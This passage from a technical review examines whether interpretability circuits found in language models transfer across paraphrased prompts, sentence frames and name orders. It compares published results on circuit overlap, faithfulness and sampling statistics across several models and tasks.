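This is good evidence that the same heads write the answer in both frames, but it reveals little about how the model determines which name to write. In each pair of prompts, the clean and corrupted versions contain different names but repeat a name in the same place, so patching between them mainly finds heads that carry the answer's identity. Munigety also didn't test whether the whole circuit stays faithful in the new frame.

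The results were less stable for smaller parts of the model. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into "features", only some of which are active at once. Some features were active mainly when a particular name was the right answer. They stayed strongly active in the new frame, but ablating one lowered the logit difference on prompts with that name as the answer by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 in the original frame. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

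The size of this decline is uncertain because the original effects were 0.67 on average and 0.34 for Sid in other experiments in the paper. Even so, a component that stays active on a new wording may not have the same effect there, so a paraphrase test requires intervening on the new prompts.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied a complete circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b. The circuit helps the model choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They built it from sentences with this structure, then tested it on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and examples from Wikipedia.

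They measured necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears under mean ablation. They measured sufficiency by replacing the circuit's activations with those from the sentence with the other grammatical number, then dividing the resulting shift in preference by the shift from changing the sentence itself. Necessity was 78% on the original frame and 67–86% on the others, while sufficiency was 83% and 78–89%, respectively. The coefficient of variation of the five sufficiency scores is 0.045, just inside Mechanistic Validity's "highly robust" band.

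Nearly all the Wikipedia examples with a singular subject have a prepositional phrase after it ("The budget of the film"), as the original frame does, so they differ from that frame less than they may seem to. Yao and colleagues also report that the circuit failed when they appended an adverb. An adverb doesn't change which verb form is correct, so this failure is evidence against the claim that the circuit explains agreement in general.

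### Strict paraphrases of word problems

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the meaning fixed more strictly. They looked for "error circuits", small sets of MLP units that contribute to a recurring mistake in maths word problems. If such a circuit causes the mistake, ablating it should make the model's answers more accurate. They found circuits for five types of mistake in each of two models, and each circuit contained less than 1% of the candidate units.

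They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the problems, changing the sentence structure and the order of the story but keeping the names, numbers, mathematical relationships and solution the same. They ablated the original circuits, without searching for new ones, on 100 rewritten problems for each type of mistake. The table shows averages over the five types.

| Model | Wording | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
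|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 1.8% | 89.0% | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reworded | 9.8% | 24.8% | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 19.6% | 94.2% | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reworded | 28.6% | 74.8% | 46.2 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose for all ten circuits, which is some evidence that the circuits don't depend entirely on the original wording. But Qwen's gain was less than a fifth as large on the new wording. Rewording alone corrected some of the full model's mistakes, but this can't explain the whole drop. On problems about an average that leaves out the lowest score, ablating the circuit raised Qwen's accuracy from 4% to 94% on the original wording, but only from 3% to 16% on the new one.

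The researchers used about four-fifths of the problems in the original-wording results to find the circuits. This probably makes the gains on that wording look larger than they would on new problems in the same style.

### New phrasing and name order across three models

Rai and colleagues ran a broader comparison with their 32 variants of IOI, the box task, addition, and continuing a repeated list. The variants differ in three ways:

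- **Complexity:** the number of people, boxes or numbers, the length of the repeated pattern, or an extra sentence about one of the people.
- **Syntax:** the order of the names, active or passive voice, the phrasing of a sum, punctuation, or which box the question asks about.
- **Domain:** letters instead of names, coloured boxes instead of lettered ones, or sums in words instead of symbols.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only Llama performed well enough to be included in all four tasks. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 test prompts from the same variant and on test prompts from related variants. The scores form a matrix with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts.

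The closest paraphrases in the study are three ways of asking for a sum, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?". In Llama, each of the three circuits scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on every phrasing. A circuit found on sums written in symbols ("10 + 50 =") scored 1.00 on one of the verbal versions. These problems are much simpler than those in *RESCUE*, which may be why the circuits transferred so well.

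Name order had a larger effect in GPT-2 small. ABBA prompts mention the right name first and BABA prompts mention it second.

| Circuit from | Score on ABBA prompts | Score on BABA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BABA prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Rai and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the circuit does about as well on the new prompts as a circuit found on those prompts. By this standard, the ABBA circuit fails on BABA prompts, where it scores 0.52 and the dedicated circuit scores 0.85. The BABA circuit succeeds on ABBA prompts, where it scores 0.55 and the dedicated circuit scores 0.59. The consistency test gives nearly the opposite result, because the ABBA circuit's scores on the two wordings vary less (coefficient of variation 0.06) than the BABA circuit's (0.21).

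Rai and colleagues' standard is more informative here than the consistency test because it shows whether another circuit of the same size would do better. None of the seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 scored above 0.61 on ABBA prompts, so the BABA circuit seems to have scored low there because those prompts are hard to explain with 5% of the edges.

Name order made less difference in the larger models. The two circuits in Qwen scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on both orders. In Llama, the ABBA circuit scored 0.85 on both orders, and the BABA circuit scored about 1.00 on both.

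### When a failure counts against the claim

A new prompt counts as a paraphrase if it preserves everything that matters under the circuit explanation. The proposed rule for IOI uses only the names and how often each occurs. Replacing "gave" with "handed" or reversing the names in the opening clause changes neither, so the circuit should work as before. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, because something it leaves out affects the result.

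If a circuit fails on a changed task, such as IOI with a third person, that may only limit the claim's scope. But the drop in *RESCUE* counts against the claim that each circuit produces a general reasoning error, because the rewritten problems require the same reasoning.

A paraphrase failure counts in this way only if the full model still behaves as it did before. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located circuits for sums written in numerals and measured whether models also used them for sums written in words. Models that didn't use the circuit almost always failed on the sums in words, while those that did succeeded some of the time. If a model stops using the circuit on the reworded prompt and also can no longer do the task, the circuit may still be the correct explanation of the original behaviour.

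A researcher can defend almost any claim about a circuit by narrowing its scope after it fails a test. For example, "this circuit identifies indirect objects" could become "this circuit completes prompts that begin with 'When' and two names", which is easier to defend but explains much less. A claim is therefore more convincing if the researcher states its scope before running the test.

Results on a changed task can also count against a claim if the proposed algorithm implies a definite outcome for that task. The rule proposed for indirect object identification (IOI), for example, implies one for prompts that repeat both names.

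### Extra mentions of a name

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occurred twice. In a harder version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench". The IOI rule discards every repeated name, so it leaves no answer in either version.

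| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still preferred "Mary", but less strongly. The circuit did much better than the full model, even though the algorithm it supposedly implements should have failed.

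Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Because the circuit's duplicate token heads act only at the second "John", ablating everything else removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated too. The circuit could detect only the repetition of the wrong name, so it always suppressed that name. In the full model, some of the same heads respond to both repetitions. For example, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary".

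The researchers then restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". This added 10 edges for one extra mention and 20 for two, and lowered the circuit's faithfulness to 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. They didn't need to add any heads to the original 26.

The result supports the choice of heads, but not the claim that the three-step rule fully describes what they do. When both names occur twice, GPT-2 still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John", so it must use something besides repetition. It may use word order, since it did better when the right name came first. Nainani and colleagues found an early head that attends much more to whichever name comes first, but they left it to later work to explain in detail how the model chooses.

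The experiment also shows a risk of testing fixed circuits on new prompts. The label "second mention of the wrong name" is harmless when only one name repeats, but it reveals the answer when both do. A faithfulness score far above 1 is a useful warning of this kind of problem.

### More people and another domain

Rai and colleagues' matrices include similar prompts. Each connection in their circuits is included at every token, so the ablation can't reveal the answer by leaving out particular positions. The table shows how the circuit found on standard IOI prompts, with both name orders mixed, scored on other variants. Scores in brackets are for circuits found on the variant itself.

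| Test prompts | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Passive | 0.55 (0.52) | 1.02 (1.06) | 0.90 (0.88) |
| Extra mention of the right name | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.85 (0.84) | 0.83 (0.98) |
| Three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Letters instead of names | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.78 (0.92) |

The standard circuit did about as well as the dedicated one on passive prompts, which end "John was given drink by". These prompts aren't true paraphrases, because the missing person is now the giver instead of the recipient. The answer is still the name that occurs once, so the result fits the proposed rule.

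On prompts with three people, the standard circuit did worse than the dedicated one in every model. Circuits found on three-person prompts did work on standard prompts, scoring 0.68, 0.95 and 0.98 in the three models. A plausible explanation is that the harder problem needs the original components and some additional ones.

Replacing names with letters caused failures in both directions in all three models. However, this variant changes the wording as well as the domain. Its prompts end "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the model predicts after "Person" instead of "to", and the same word precedes every letter. The failures could come from the new domain or from the new wording.

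The study compared 136 pairs of variants across all four tasks. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. To allow for sampling noise, the researchers counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the differences they typically saw when they resampled the test prompts.

These totals give little evidence about paraphrase, because 98 of the pairs vary the number of boxes or which box the question asks about. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. The totals also count small and large failures equally. Two of the five addition pairs failed in one direction, but the largest shortfall among those circuits was about 0.03.

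### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume that one circuit explains every prompt in a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion from new searches on different templates. Rai and colleagues propose an alternative called data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts by how the model appears to process them and then searches each group separately. Their version has four steps:

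1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the model's answer on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total contribution.
3. Reduce these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Find a circuit for each group and score it on test prompts from the whole dataset.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method put prompts from only one task in each group. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. Different groups' circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups.

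For the other 129 pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. In these within-task tests, the researchers also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which they wouldn't know for an unlabelled dataset. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model's method changes and don't yet have a reliable way to decide which group's circuit should explain a new prompt.

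## Does a new search on reworded prompts find the same circuit, and does a difference matter?

Besides testing a fixed circuit on new prompts, a researcher can repeat the search on reworded prompts and compare the two circuits. In the published comparisons, rewording an instruction usually changes the circuit only a little more than drawing new prompts in the old wording does, while a new template or a different name order can change it much more. The size of the change doesn't settle whether the model uses the same mechanism, because searches often return different edges for the same computation, and the same attention head can respond to different information in different templates.

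The usual measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, is strict. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a 100-edge circuit lies inside a 200-edge one, the index is only 0.5.

### Repeating the search

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much circuits vary between repeated searches. It covers IOI, the year task and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb), in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The searches used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each prompt, it multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the corrupted and clean prompts by the gradient of the task score, averaged over several steps between the two prompts. It then averages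 these estimates over the dataset and builds a circuit from the edges with the largest averages.

The study repeated the search on paraphrased prompts, on new datasets of the same kind, and on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits and the average circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

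| Data for the repeated searches | Jaccard, all tasks | Error, all tasks | Jaccard without agreement | Error without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published averages cover different tasks, because the study did not paraphrase the very simple agreement prompts. The last two columns leave that task out of every row, using the study's separate results for each model and task. This widens the gap in Jaccard index between paraphrases and bootstrap samples.

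The bootstrap row is a poor baseline, though. On IOI, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 66% with bootstrap samples, 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the bootstrap searches probably started from a different kind of dataset. The new datasets are a closer match for the paraphrases because their circuit errors are similar. On that comparison, rewording the prompts disturbed the circuits no more than using new prompts did.

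Some of the circuits were also too small to explain much. When the study varied the search settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. In circuits this small, a single edge has a large effect on the index. For example, two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 0.71.

The KL divergences in the study are implausibly low. The Llama circuits with an error of 66% have a reported mean KL of 0.0000055 nats. Two distributions that close can have different top tokens only if the leading tokens are almost exactly tied, which is unlikely on two-thirds of the prompts. The code may have divided the KL by the vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama. If so, the real mean would be about 0.7 nats.

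Searches disagree partly because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a simpler version of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Many edges therefore have scores near the cut-off, and a small change in the dataset moves them in or out of the circuit.

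### The overlap between two halves of the data

A 60% overlap between the circuits found for two wordings means little unless the researcher also knows how much circuits from separate searches on the same wording overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures this for models that rate text. For each task, the researchers split the prompts randomly into two halves, searched each half separately and computed the Jaccard index between the two circuits. They repeated this for ten splits.

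The average is a ceiling for the paraphrase test, because we have no reason to expect reworded prompts to match the originals better than two halves of the originals match each other. Noise in the search and any interchangeable routes through the model already lower this average. If the two halves overlap by 65% and the two wordings by 62%, nearly all of the difference between the wordings' circuits would have appeared without any rewording.

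The study's main example is Qwen2.5-7B on a task that asks whether one statement follows from another. With 200 edges per circuit, the circuits found with the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65–70% for circuits found on two halves of the data. The table gives the results at 100 edges for all six combinations of model and task. The last column is for the harder paraphrase, which also renames fields such as "Premise".

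| Model and task | Two halves | Instruction reworded | Fields renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| Average | 65% | 62% | 42% |

The average supports the researchers' conclusion that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling does, but their example is one of the most favourable. In four of the six rows, the reworded instruction is 8 to 18 points below the ceiling.

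Renaming the fields has a much larger effect. The average overlap falls to 42%, within the 24–49% range for circuits from different judgement tasks, so by this measure new field names change the circuit about as much as a new task does. The same components still tend to appear. With 100 edges, the original circuits and those for the harder paraphrase shared 51–66% of their attention heads and MLP layers.

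Two of the reworded circuits exceed the ceiling, which suggests that the ceiling is too low. Each half's circuit comes from fewer prompts, so it is noisier than one from the full set. The paraphrases also probably contain the same sentences as the original prompts, whereas the two halves contain different ones. A fairer ceiling would compare two separate samples, each as large as those in the paraphrase test.

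### Does each template have its own circuit?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes, more pessimistically, that different templates activate different circuits. The researchers searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which used a mixture of templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness gap was below 0.2, then compared every pair of circuits. They did this for IOI, the year task and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and the openly available Pythia-160M.

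The circuits varied with the template in every case. They varied most for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* averages edge scores over a whole dataset before it builds a circuit. Its IOI prompts come from Wang and colleagues' generator, which mixes 15 templates, so each circuit may include edges for several of them. Two such circuits can look alike even if the model handles each template differently. Building a separate circuit for each prompt exposes those differences. Circuits could also group by template and still overlap heavily across templates, because grouping requires only that circuits for prompts with the same template be more similar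 than circuits for prompts with different ones.

The choice of task may explain the most extreme result, since the other study did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. One of the agreement templates is called "plural_1", which suggests that some templates differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. If so, they are not paraphrases, because the correct verb changes. The choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies include IOI in GPT-2 small. The size of the rewording probably matters too, since the circuits for rating tasks changed much more when the researchers renamed the fields.

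The search method is a less likely explanation for the differences between templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses a modified EAP-IG that weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts from a single template, its circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's. The modified method reduces sampling noise, but the circuits still differ between templates.

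The researchers also tested whether sparse training leads a model to use one circuit for all templates. They ran Gao and colleagues' transformers, in which most weights are zero, on two coding tasks. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for the two tasks. The sparser models may be reusing the same few components for everything.

They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task has unlimited possible templates. The overlaps alone don't support such a strong conclusion, because two circuits that share few edges might still work equally well on each other's prompts. Either circuit would then be an adequate account of both sets of prompts.

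### Name order and sentence frame

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* separates changes in sentence frame from changes in name order, which other comparisons mix together. Its IOI prompts combine 15 sentence frames with both name orders, ABBA (correct name first) and BABA (correct name second). The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity.

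In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into one group for ABBA and one for BABA, with no clear grouping by sentence frame. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the frames. A paraphrase that has little effect in one model can therefore have a large effect in another. The GPT-2 result fits the transfer experiments. Munigety's name mover heads kept nearly the same scores in a new frame, while Rai and colleagues' ABBA circuit did much worse on BABA prompts than a circuit found on those prompts.

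The method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and traces backwards through the attention heads. For each head that attends to a token, it looks for the earlier outputs that caused the attention. It splits those outputs into directions that the head can detect, then removes the most influential ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed directions are the "signals" the head received. Two circuits count as different if they connect the same components through different signals, so this comparison is stricter than one based on edges alone.

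Comparing only the lists of heads in two circuits would miss differences in the signals those heads receive. L9H9, the name mover with the largest effect in Munigety's experiments, is in both the ABBA and BABA circuits of GPT-2 small. But the signals it receives at the final token in the two circuits have a negative cosine similarity, meaning that they point in partly opposite directions. In a BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 uses this mark to find the name. In an ABBA prompt, the right name comes first, so that cue isn't available and L9H9 responds to more general signs of repeated structure.

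The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them from text that activates each one. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small met the researchers' standard for being interpretable. The difference between the signals doesn't depend on these descriptions. If that difference is confirmed, it weakens the claim that GPT-2 follows one rule for both orders, even though the same head writes the answer in each.

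Translated prompts show a similar pattern. The researchers traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The languages shared many components, but the signals were partly specific to each language. Name order still had a larger effect than language. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order.

### Different edges with the same function

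Bayat Makou and colleagues directly tested whether structural differences affect what circuits do. In their task, the model should copy a token from earlier in a meaningless sequence. Each prompt contains five tokens and a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and the correct output is the target. The researchers varied how common the prompt's tokens were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three samples each. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

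Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference in Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. This structural difference alone could be read as evidence that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

To measure what the differing edges contribute, the researchers then started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own band. Edges specialised for rare or common words should have helped their own band much more than the others. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

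They also looked for a core of edges shared across the five conditions. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in three or more conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges found in all five recovered much less, from 67% in the 160-million-parameter model to 14% in the largest. Keeping only the edges found in every condition can therefore discard most of a working mechanism if the search picks a different one of several equivalent edges each time.

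Three searches on different samples of prompts from the same band showed how much of the variation between circuits is noise. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet circuits did about as well on prompts from the other samples as on the prompts used to find them.

One result suggests that the differences between circuits matter functionally. In the largest model, circuits from the rare band reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits from common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The rare-band circuits are somewhat larger and tend to contain a greater share of the common-band circuits' edges than the common-band circuits contain of theirs. The mechanism may be the same in both cases, but searching only common tokens would have missed edges that matter for rare ones, so a transfer test has to run in both directions.

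These comparisons also depend on cutting individual edges. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where it went from about 0.12 to almost perfect. Under this method, two circuits found with different wordings could both look adequate while lacking edges they need.

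The fourth test, an interchange intervention, copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, the donor, into a run on another prompt. Models with at least 160 million parameters then output the donor's target at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

This is limited evidence for a shared mechanism because the reported results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, and copying the answer into another run would change the output regardless of how the model had computed it. The test shows that the models represent the answer in the same form across bands. To compare how they compute it, the researchers would have to swap an intermediate result from an earlier stage.

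Because the study varies token frequency and keeps the prompt's structure fixed, it can't establish that circuit differences between paraphrases are equally harmless. Its closest test of this removed the ten unrelated tokens from the prompt in the 160-million-parameter model. The circuits for the short and standard prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.54, but the edges specific to one version were nearly as useful for the other. The researchers also placed the target before the five tokens to try to create a case with truly different mechanisms. The model failed that task completely, so it is unknown how reliably their tests would detect a real difference.

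### How different can two working circuits be?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. They found a circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The first circuit has 1,158 edges and the second has 1,289, but they share only 96 (a Jaccard index of 0.041). With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

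Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice that. Even so, this is strong evidence that a low Jaccard index doesn't imply a difference in task accuracy. Both searches used the same prompts, so wording can't explain why the two sets of edges differ.

It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either one, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, but the model still fails. The 96 edges that the circuits share may be essential, or the many active edges outside the second circuit may interfere with it. The researchers also found an IOI circuit with only three edges, which suggests that this kind of search can find routes to the right answer that the intact model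 hardly uses.

The accuracy score depends only on which of the two names is more probable, so comparing each circuit with the full model by KL divergence would be a stricter test of whether the circuits are interchangeable.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found a case where a paraphrase gave a better circuit for the original prompt than the prompt itself did. They used EAP-IG to search for a circuit that explains GPT-2 small's answer to a single IOI prompt. The circuit from that prompt failed to recover the model's behaviour, but circuits from some randomly chosen paraphrases recovered it with few edges.

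If the model had used a separate mechanism for each wording, the original prompt's own circuit should have done best. Wu and Barez attribute its failure to do so to noisy gradients and to the method's scoring of each edge separately, which ignores how edges work together. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. With 1,000 edges, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

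This is only one example, and trying several paraphrases gives several chances to find a good circuit. But the example suggests another reason for caution about the comparisons in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, which also rely on gradients from single prompts. Random noise alone wouldn't make circuits group by template, but it could make the groups look more different than the model's actual computations are.

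### When a structural difference coincides with a behavioural one

Swapping the numbers in an addition problem doesn't change the answer, so "12 + 3456" and "3456 + 12" are close to paraphrases. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared such problems in Gemma-2-2B, grouping them by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, which made 64 groups. Sun ranked every edge by its effect in each group and correlated the rankings, instead of selecting circuits and computing their Jaccard index. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, at which a tiny change in score can add or remove an edge.

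At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the groups formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second, except when the lengths differed by only one digit. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that fully applied the rule that order doesn't matter when adding should show neither difference.

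The correlation doesn't prove that the differences between the circuits cause the errors. Larger errors might change the edge scores, since the scores measure each edge's effect on the model's performance. Still, the difference in accuracy is a reason to investigate, which low overlap alone would not be.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives a more direct example from subject-verb agreement. The researchers found a circuit on one prompt and could use it to make the model favour plural verbs. When they tried to do the same on another prompt with that circuit, the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is a single case, but the same circuit had opposite effects on the two prompts, so noise in which edges the search selects is a less satisfactory explanation.

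### Testing structure, then function, then internal states

These results suggest an order for running the tests when a researcher wants to know whether a model handles two wordings of a prompt the same way.

1. **Compare structure with a resampling ceiling.** The researcher draws two separate samples of names and objects, writes each in both wordings, and searches all four sets at the same circuit size. The overlap between the first sample in wording A and the second sample in wording B can then be compared with the overlap between the two samples in wording A, and with the same figure for wording B.
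2. **Score each circuit on the other wording's prompts.** For each wording, the researcher compares the transferred circuit with the one found on those prompts, cutting individual edges. KL divergence shows whether the circuits also agree on words outside the task.
3. **Swap internal states between the wordings.** The researcher chooses an intermediate variable, patches it from wording A into wording B, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The same swap within one wording provides the baseline.

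Once the searches are done, the structural comparison takes little extra compute. It can show that an apparent difference is only search noise, but not that a difference matters. If the circuits for the two wordings overlap by 40% and the ceiling is 70%, the second test might still find that both circuits work equally well on both wordings. The researcher could then treat them as alternative descriptions of the same behaviour, as in most of Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparisons. If one circuit fails on the other wording, it lacks something the model needs there, which could be a few extra edges or a different algorithm.

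The third test is still needed when overlap is high. The circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts both contain L9H9, and either circuit might do well on both orders, but the head still seems to use different cues to find the right name. In IOI, the researcher could swap the position signal that the S-inhibition heads carry, taking it from a prompt that begins with "While" and patching it into one that begins with "Then" and has the repeated name in the other position. If the model encodes position the same way in both frames, its preference for the right name should fall by about as much as it does after the same swap between two "Then" prompts.

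*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a swap of this kind between output formats, which differ more than paraphrases do. The researchers found components that the models use both for ratings from 1 to 5 and for labels such as "yes" and "no". They patched these components' activations from prompts with a confidently positive label into rating prompts whose most likely rating was below 4. If the shared components represent the judgement in the same form, the rating should rise to 4 or 5. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and task, this happened on fewer than 7% of the prompts. The highest rate was 58%, for Llama-3.1-8B on a task about which answers people prefer. The average rating often rose slightly, so some information carried over, but the activations were usually not interchangeable even though both circuits contained the same components.

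## How many wordings, and what statistics, make a pass meaningful?

Studies so far rarely use more than 15 wordings of a task, even with thousands of prompts. A consistency test is supposed to indicate how a circuit would do on untested wordings, so the number of wordings matters more than the number of prompts. A thousand prompts from five templates give only five observations of how wording affects the score.

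### The wording as the unit of sampling

Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring variation between wordings the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, demonstrated it by asking GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words, using 500 random lists for each of two wordings. GPT-4 answered correctly 61% of the time when the question came before the list and 89% of the time when it came after. The usual margin of error for the lower figure is about 4 percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists, so a researcher who tried one wording would have had a precise estimate for that wording but a misleading one for the task.

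Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for prompts that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates. With 1,000 prompts from five templates and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 48, and the ordinary standard error is 4.6 times too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns of errors of this size and recommends always reporting ρ and the number of groups. Adding prompts to the same five templates would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 50 at this ρ.

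The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a question, its paraphrases and all the model's answers as one unit, which reduces 195 rows to 75 units for one measurement. That suits a claim about questions in general. For a claim about wordings, all the names and objects inserted into one template form a single unit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both items and prompt variants as random draws, so that its estimates apply beyond the ones sampled. A circuit study could do the same with names and templates.

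### An interval for five scores

Consider again the circuit that scored 0.88, 0.85, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.41 on five wordings, and suppose each score is an average over many prompts. A 95% interval for its mean score across all wordings takes three steps:

1. The mean is 0.78, and the standard deviation is 0.208. The calculation divides by four instead of five because it estimates the spread among all wordings from a sample.
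2. The standard error is 0.208/√5, or 0.093.
3. For five observations, the 95% multiplier from the *t* distribution is 2.78. The margin is therefore 0.26, and the interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.04.

The mean is above Mechanistic Validity's minimum of 0.70 for sufficiency, but the interval extends far below it. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take 29 wordings to bring the lower end above 0.70.

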